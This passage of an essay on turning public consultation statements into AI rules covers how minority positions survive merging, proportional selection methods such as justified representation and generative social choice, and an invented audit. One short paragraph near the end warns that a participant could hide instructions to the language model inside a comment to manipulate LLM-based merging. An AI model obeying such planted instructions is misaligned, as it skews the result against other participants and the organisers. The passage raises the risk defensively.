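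Newer models seem to be about as good as people at finding the main themes. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a researcher read a random 200 of 1,414 student comments and identified six themes. GPT-6 Astra read all of them and also identified six. The combined list had seven, so each had found one that the other hadn't. The model then labelled the comments, and agreed with a human researcher on 95.9 per cent of decisions about whether a theme was present. This figure makes the model look a little better than it is. If a typical comment mentions one of the seven themes, someone who marked every theme as absent would be right 86 per cent of the time. If a theme appears in only one comment in a hundred, missing every instance would lower the agreement on that theme by one percentage point.

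Human analysis can also miss rare views. Officials who analyse a large consultation by hand usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and Department for Transport guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. If one person in a thousand raises an idea, a random sample of 200 has only an 18 per cent chance of including it. CAT processes every response, so it may pick up ideas that a sample would miss.

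## Keeping minority positions and checking that they survived

Organisers can take precautions at each stage of a merge, and anyone judging the merge can ask which precautions they took. AI projects have tested few of these precautions, so some of the evidence comes from medical research. Organisers there ask patients, carers and clinicians what researchers should study, then combine hundreds or thousands of overlapping suggestions.

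### Grouping and merging

The easiest precaution is to sort similar statements into groups without deleting any, so that whoever writes the rule can read the whole group, including the exceptions and reasons. This only adds reading time, but it doesn't protect minority positions if nobody reads the group. Software could help by listing the most unusual statements first, whereas Bell and colleagues' method hides them from the model that writes the rule.

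The organiser should then merge two statements only if each implies the other, which is the same as the strict test of whether two rules always lead to the same answer. The simple rule about keeping conversations private and the version with an exception for a child in danger fail this test, because an AI that reports that a child is in danger breaks only the simple rule.

Sometimes one statement implies another, but not the reverse. A ban on AI giving medical advice to anyone includes a ban on giving it to children, but someone who asked only for the narrower ban may want adults to get advice. Merging the two statements because the narrower one seems redundant would count that person as a supporter of the general ban.

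This test makes the list longer. It would have stopped Huang and colleagues from merging the request for "all possible solutions" into a rule about facts. Nobody has measured how much longer a typical list would be. The nearest evidence comes from Moral Graph Elicitation, where Klingefjord and colleagues used similar criteria with a live check by participants, most of whom accepted the results. An organiser who needs a shorter list can still join two different statements in one sentence, as long as the sentence keeps both demands and the record lists their supporters separately.

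### Records and second opinions

A provenance record links each final rule to every statement that went into it. A useful record has a row for each statement, with its original words, the decision at each stage, who made it and why, and the number of the final rule. At a minute per statement, recording 275 statements would take less than five hours if staff fill in the record as they work, but reconstructing it afterwards takes much longer. A simple program can also check that every statement appears somewhere, which would probably have caught the missing and repeated entries in the merge table from Collective Constitutional AI.

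One medical project kept a log of this kind. For *Potential research priorities for understanding and treating severe paranoia (persecutory delusions)*, one researcher made the decisions about shortening a list of suggested questions, two others supervised, and the whole steering group could read the log. Two people also rated 285 of the questions, 19 per cent of the total, to decide which to remove. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By then a single researcher had removed the duplicates and reworded the questions, so the double rating did not cover the work most like merging. The project also removed questions with more than one possible meaning, but an organiser who can contact the author could instead ask what the question meant.

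Having two teams merge the statements independently would cover that gap but would double the work. The teams could start with a fifth of the statements and continue only if they often disagree. When one team merges a pair and the other doesn't, the organiser should keep the statements apart until someone has reviewed them. The teams also need to differ from each other, because two groups of colleagues from the same office may miss the same things, and so may two runs of the same language model.

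### Going back to the participants

Social scientists often show participants their findings and ask for corrections, a practice called member checking. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* describes it as a widely respected way to make interpretations more trustworthy. The results of member checking vary a lot in practice.

In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, researchers invited 31 participants to check transcripts of their discussions. Seven did, and none of their corrections affected the analysis. In *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a study of healthcare workplaces, researchers sent short summaries of their interpretations to all 17 participants. Nobody asked for a change, and the researchers sensibly didn't take this as agreement. Checking had more effect in *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, where six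 participants worked through the analysis with researchers. The participants corrected concepts that didn't fit their experience and combined some overlapping ideas.

These are small studies of different things, but they suggest that people contribute more when someone sits down with them than when they receive a document. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* warns that participants often struggle to judge findings that combine many people's answers, and that their corrections can be hard to reconcile. An organiser can make the task easier by showing each author the original statement next to the merged rule and asking, "What did you ask for that this rule leaves out?" A general question about satisfaction is less likely to reveal a lost exception. The main extra work is keeping contact details and chasing replies, and silence shouldn't count as approval.

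The people who wrote the original statements can confirm that a rule matches what they meant, but other participants haven't agreed to the new wording. A second vote deals with this, and organisers who set medical research priorities routinely hold one. *Ideometrics* describes the process used by partnerships run with the James Lind Alliance, a British organisation that helps set research priorities. The partnerships merge overlapping suggestions into broader questions, remove those that existing research has answered, and send the rest back to patients, carers and clinicians for another survey. Some partnerships count each group's choices separately. The 25 to 30 most popular questions then usually go to a final workshop.

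In Collective Constitutional AI, participants cast 38 votes each on average, so a second vote on the 34 merged principles would have taken them about as long as the first. Organisers should also ask participants about the list as a whole. Bell and colleagues found that factual accuracy was the most important reason for preferring one list to another, although people rated principles about accuracy much like any others when they saw them one at a time.

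A second vote is risky for minorities because it gives the majority another chance to reject a rule. The organiser can reduce this risk by asking authors whether the wording is accurate and separately asking all participants whether the rule is acceptable. A rule that fails only because its authors say it is inaccurate should be rewritten rather than dropped.

The remaining precaution is to publish what was dropped and why, so that outsiders can look for patterns in the omissions. With a provenance record this takes little extra work, though the organiser may have to describe abusive statements instead of quoting them and remove details that identify people. Snow and colleagues (2015) examined a medical exercise that had rejected many suggestions at the start. They wanted to know whose suggestions the organisers had rejected most often, and what those people had asked for. Nobody could do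 the same analysis for an AI consultation that published only its final rules.

### Reserving places for minorities

These precautions help a statement reach the vote, or survive after it, in a form its author would recognise. They don't help if the selection method picks only views that most people share. Researchers in social choice theory have proposed a requirement for elected committees, called justified representation. If n people vote and k statements can be selected, then in any group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement, at least one person must agree with a selected statement.

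Suppose 100 people vote on statements for five places, so a group needs 20 members to claim one. Sixty people agree with five versions of "stay neutral". Another 20 agree only with "label headings for screen readers", and the last 20 only with "when a user asks from within a faith, answer from that faith's teachings". If the five statements with the most votes win, all five are versions of "stay neutral", and the other 40 people get no statement they agree with. Justified representation requires the other two statements to each have a place. Merging the five versions before the vote would also give them places, since only three statements would then compete for five places.

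A simple procedure meets the requirement:

1. Choose the statement that the most people agree with, and set those people aside.
2. Choose the statement that the most remaining people agree with, and set them aside too.
3. Continue until no statement has 20 supporters among the people who remain.
4. Fill any places left over by another method, such as group-aware consensus.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, tested this requirement on ten questions about campus protests that Americans had discussed on Remesh, selecting eight comments per question. When they chose the comments with the most support, 18 per cent of people agreed with none of the selected comments, and adding the requirement cut this to 5 per cent. When they instead ranked comments by support in the least supportive of three groups (left-wing, centrist and right-wing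 participants), the requirement cut the share from 15 to 4 per cent.

Without the requirement, the selected comments scored only about 5 or 6 per cent higher on the measures used to rank them. One or two comments were enough to meet the requirement for each question, which left at least six places to fill by score. In theory, the difference can be much larger when people's opinions don't fall into a few clear groups. The software had also inferred most of the votes, because each participant had voted on only a few comments.

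*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared more methods on some of the same data. On controversial questions, choosing the most popular opinions represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Methods that enforce representation did best when only a few opinions could be selected, but no method was best on every measure. Hafid and colleagues also point out that a new and very unpopular opinion can still be left out because it has too few supporters to qualify.

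With 1,002 participants and 75 places, as in Collective Constitutional AI, 14 people would be enough for a claim, far fewer than a threshold of about 72 per cent in both opinion groups would require. But justified representation is a weak guarantee for AI rules, because nearly everyone agrees with a rule like "be honest". Once that rule has a place, all its supporters count as represented, including 14 blind participants whose request for headings was dropped. Even in the smaller example, if one of the 20 people who wanted headings also agreed with "stay neutral", the other 19 would lose their claim.

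Organisers also need to know who agrees with what. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) describes a Polis consultation on ride-sharing in Taiwan in which participants voted on average on about 5 per cent of the 197 comments. The standard Polis method of listing popular comments doesn't guarantee justified representation even when every participant has voted on every comment.

### Generative social choice

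In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger requirement, called balanced justified representation, and a way to write new statements that meet it. Each selected statement represents an equal share of the participants, so with 100 people and five places, each statement is matched with 20 people. Participants also rate statements on a scale instead of only agreeing or disagreeing. A list fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 or higher, but all rate the statement matched with them below 5. This prevents a popular but bland rule from representing everybody, and gives a large enough group that feels strongly about something else a claim to be represented.

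The method uses a language model to write the statements and to predict how participants would rate them. For 100 people and five statements, it works as follows:

1. Participants describe their views at length and rate a few example statements.
2. The language model drafts a statement that at least 20 people should rate as highly as possible. In mathematical terms, it tries to maximise the twentieth-highest rating.
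3. The model predicts every participant's rating of the draft. The software matches the statement with the 20 people who have the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
4. The process repeats with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues proved that the final list meets their requirement if the drafts and predictions are perfect. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it correctly identified the higher of two ratings 86.7 per cent of the time. It was poor at identifying participants who might agree with each other, so the researchers grouped them with clustering software and used the model only to write the drafts. They told it to avoid anything that a member of the group fundamentally disagreed with. This is a sensible way to win support, but it could remove an exception that only one of the 20 people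 wanted.

In August 2024, the researchers tested the method on abortion policy with 100 US residents. Three of the five resulting statements supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them with each statement. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one chose a rating below "well".

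This is an impressive result for five short statements, but the test was generous because the researchers matched people with statements after seeing their ratings, in whatever way gave the highest average. The people who rated the statements also hadn't written the original opinions, so the test doesn't show whether anyone's own words survived. The elaborate method was only slightly better than a simple one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings.

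The largest group with a possible complaint had five members. They gave the top rating to a statement on the simpler method's list that called for making abortion a crime in all cases, and a lower rating to the statement they were matched with. With five places on the list, a group needs 20 people to get one, so the method worked as intended when it left them out. Including a minority of 5 per cent requires a longer list or a different method.

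*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. If 80 people share 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a ten-word statement needs five supporters. The paper's software, PROSE, looks for statements of different lengths that people would rate very highly, and adds one only if it has enough supporters for its length. When it finds no more, it lowers the required rating slightly and searches again, until everyone has a statement.

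The word limit also stops a small group from appearing larger than it is. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one view and one who holds the opposite. A list with one sentence for each view meets the basic requirement but makes the split look even. Boehmer and colleagues' requirement gives the majority view nine-tenths of the words.

PROSE was tested on three sets of drug reviews, each from 80 patients, and on comments from 41 residents of Bowling Green. The table shows average predicted satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 6.

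| Data | PROSE | Five statements of any length | One request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.05 | 2.76 |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 2.75 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

PROSE did best each time, even though the lists of five statements were two to three times as long. The least satisfied quarter of people also did better, which matters more for minorities than the average does. But GPT-4o produced all the scores, and no patient or resident rated anything. GPT-4o's instructions differed from those in PROSE, and the two sets of predictions matched fairly poorly. The researchers had also picked the 41 residents so that their suggestions overlapped, which left few isolated views to lose. Each run took 31 to 65 minutes, so computing time isn't a serious obstacle.

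Fish and colleagues suggest a check that would suit any merge. After the software writes its list, participants vote on it alongside statements that other participants wrote. The organiser adopts the list only if no participant's statement reveals an overlooked group large enough to deserve a place. This requires another vote, but it prevents a mistaken prediction from determining the outcome alone.

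Proportional methods give a small group a small share. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) considers a different standard for AI answers on political issues, under which each side should approve of an answer equally. This gives a smaller side more weight than its size alone would. The standard suits a single answer that people on both sides will read, but to apply it to a list of rules, someone would first have to decide what the sides are.

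### Conditional rules and minority reports

A list of opinions can include opposite views on abortion, but a model can't follow opposite rules for the same prompt. Some conflicts disappear if a rule applies only in certain situations. For example, a model can follow both "When a user asks from within a faith, answer from that faith's teachings" and "Do not assume that users are religious", because the two rules cover different conversations.

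Klingefjord and colleagues built this idea into their method. Their moral graph records which of two values participants considered wiser in a particular context, so a value can take priority in one context without taking priority in others. They report that values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion. A small group can therefore have a large influence on the conversations that concern it most.

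Conditional rules don't work well when training draws a rule at random for each comparison. If a list has 75 rules and a training run has 182,831 comparisons, each rule comes up about 2,400 times. If only one prompt in a hundred involves a user's faith, the rule about faith would be relevant in about 24 of those comparisons. The developer should draw that rule whenever its condition applies. A long document that a model learns as a whole avoids the problem, but the model still has to recognise when a condition applies. Some users won't want to reveal their religion to get a suitable answer, and others may lie about who they are to get round a restriction.

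Developers could also keep an unusual view as a worked example. Caputo compares AI models to judges, who work out what a rule means from earlier cases, and discusses training methods that use cases in this way. An example can include details that would make a rule too long. Klingefjord and colleagues object that such methods require someone to decide beforehand who counts as an expert on each case.

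Some views can't become a rule of any kind. The Christian participant who wanted ChatGPT to support religious users, "but only with fellow Christians", would presumably object to a rule that helped people of every faith. An organiser who rejects this view can still publish a minority report that states it accurately, gives the number of people who held it and their reasons, and explains why it was rejected. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly recommends that experts who review AI systems disclose how far they agree and why they differ, and not force an average where there is no consensus.

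A minority report takes little work and prevents a false impression of agreement. It also gives whoever revises the rules something to reconsider. But it doesn't change what the model does, so an organiser shouldn't use it for a view that could be written as a conditional rule. If only two or three people held the view, the report may need to leave out details that would identify them.

### A worked audit

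In an invented example, a consultation has 1,000 participants, who each submit one statement. Sixty ask for some version of the rule about answering from within a user's faith. They are a minority by content because few people raised the idea, though others may agree with it. The organiser identifies the 60 before looking at the final rules, to avoid choosing a group because the rules served it badly.

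After the merge, the organiser shows everyone the final list and asks whether any rule expresses what they meant. Of the 60, 27 say yes (45 per cent), as do 846 of the other 940 (90 per cent). The overall figure of 87 per cent would probably please the organiser, but publishing it alone would hide the gap between the two groups.

The margin of error for the 60 is about 13 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/60)). If they are a random sample of people who hold this view, the true figure is probably between 32 and 58 per cent, far below 90. If the organiser cares only about these 60 and all of them answered, there is no sampling error. Some people say yes to be polite, but this should affect both groups, so the gap between them is more informative than either percentage.

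The provenance record then helps to explain the 33 who said no. In this consultation, participants voted before the organiser merged anything.

| Stage of loss | People | Entry in the record | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 4 | Removed as religious promotion | Check whether moderators treated similar statements alike |
| Vote | 6 | Versions that named a single faith had too little support | Minority report |
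| Merging | 15 | Merged into "treat every religion with respect" | Separate them and write a conditional rule |
| Rewording | 5 | Became "Choose the response that shows the most knowledge of the user's faith" | Correct the wording and ask the authors again |
| Unknown | 3 | No entry | Find the original statements |

Merging was the largest cause, but it accounted for fewer than half of the losses. The 15 people had already won the vote, so the organiser can't say that their view was unpopular. If new wording satisfied these 15, as well as the five whose statements changed in rewording and the three with no entry, the figure would rise to 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent, without any change to the vote threshold.

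In the audit, 94 of the 127 dissatisfied people were also outside the minority it was designed to check. They may have nothing in common, or they may include another group that nobody thought to look for. The obvious next step would be to read their statements. A coverage score like the one Mahajan used could suggest whom to contact first, but it shouldn't replace asking them.

The results depend on how many people reply. If the 60 responded at the same rate as the women offered their transcripts, only about 14 would answer, and the margin of error would double to 26 points. For a view that only one or two people hold, percentages are useless, and the organiser should read the record and contact those people.

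The audit can't detect the views of people who never took part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a public discussion if AI helped to run it, especially those sceptical about AI. A consultation that uses AI to merge statements may therefore lose some critics before it starts, and everyone who remains could still be satisfied with the rules. The audit also can't show whether a model follows the rules, so someone has to test the model's answers.

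### Objections to protecting minorities

One objection is that these protections help people who cheat. If 14 supporters can claim one of 75 places, so can one person with 14 accounts. Under a proportional method, someone who added 200 fake participants to a consultation with 1,002 real ones could claim about 12 of the 75 places. Group-aware consensus wouldn't let the cheater add a rule unless other groups agreed, although the cheater could block rules if the software put the fake participants in their own group. Clone-robust weights reduce the effect of many similar statements but not of fake votes. Organisers who reserve places for minorities therefore need to verify that participants are real, which costs money and may discourage people who value their privacy.

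Fish et al. and Boehmer et al. warn that a participant could also manipulate methods that use language models by hiding instructions to the model in a comment. An audit might not reveal this, but a vote on the final list would let people reject the result.

Minorities can also make harmful demands. Justified representation depends only on numbers, so 14 people who want an AI to insult an ethnic group have the same claim to representation as 14 who want readable headings. Organisers should set limits before they see the statements and apply them to everybody. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that no survey or weighted vote can justify taking away fundamental rights. The argument is mainly about majorities but applies equally to a small group with a reserved place. Someone still has to decide where the limits are, and a moderator who dislikes religion could treat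 the 60 statements about faith as harmful. Publishing the reasons for each removal makes such bias easier to spot.

Longer lists also contain more conflicts. A list of 75 rules has 2,775 pairs to check, and a list of 150 has 11,175. At ten seconds a pair, that increases the work from about eight hours to 31. But a rule that disagrees with others can be useful. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method in which each principle votes on which of two answers is better. The method deliberately includes some principles that disagree with those already chosen, because they correct cases that the others would get wrong. A conflict between "stay neutral" and "take a side when the evidence is clear" may also help a model, as long as the developer specifies which has priority.

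Some minority positions should lose. Developers have good reasons to reject a rule that most people oppose and that would affect everyone, and a list that included every view would be useless. A minority can reasonably expect that other people will consider its actual position and that it will learn the result. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on the idea that AI should be an ordained minister, and few supported it. The request for "all possible solutions" won the vote but was lost in the merge, although no one had argued against it.
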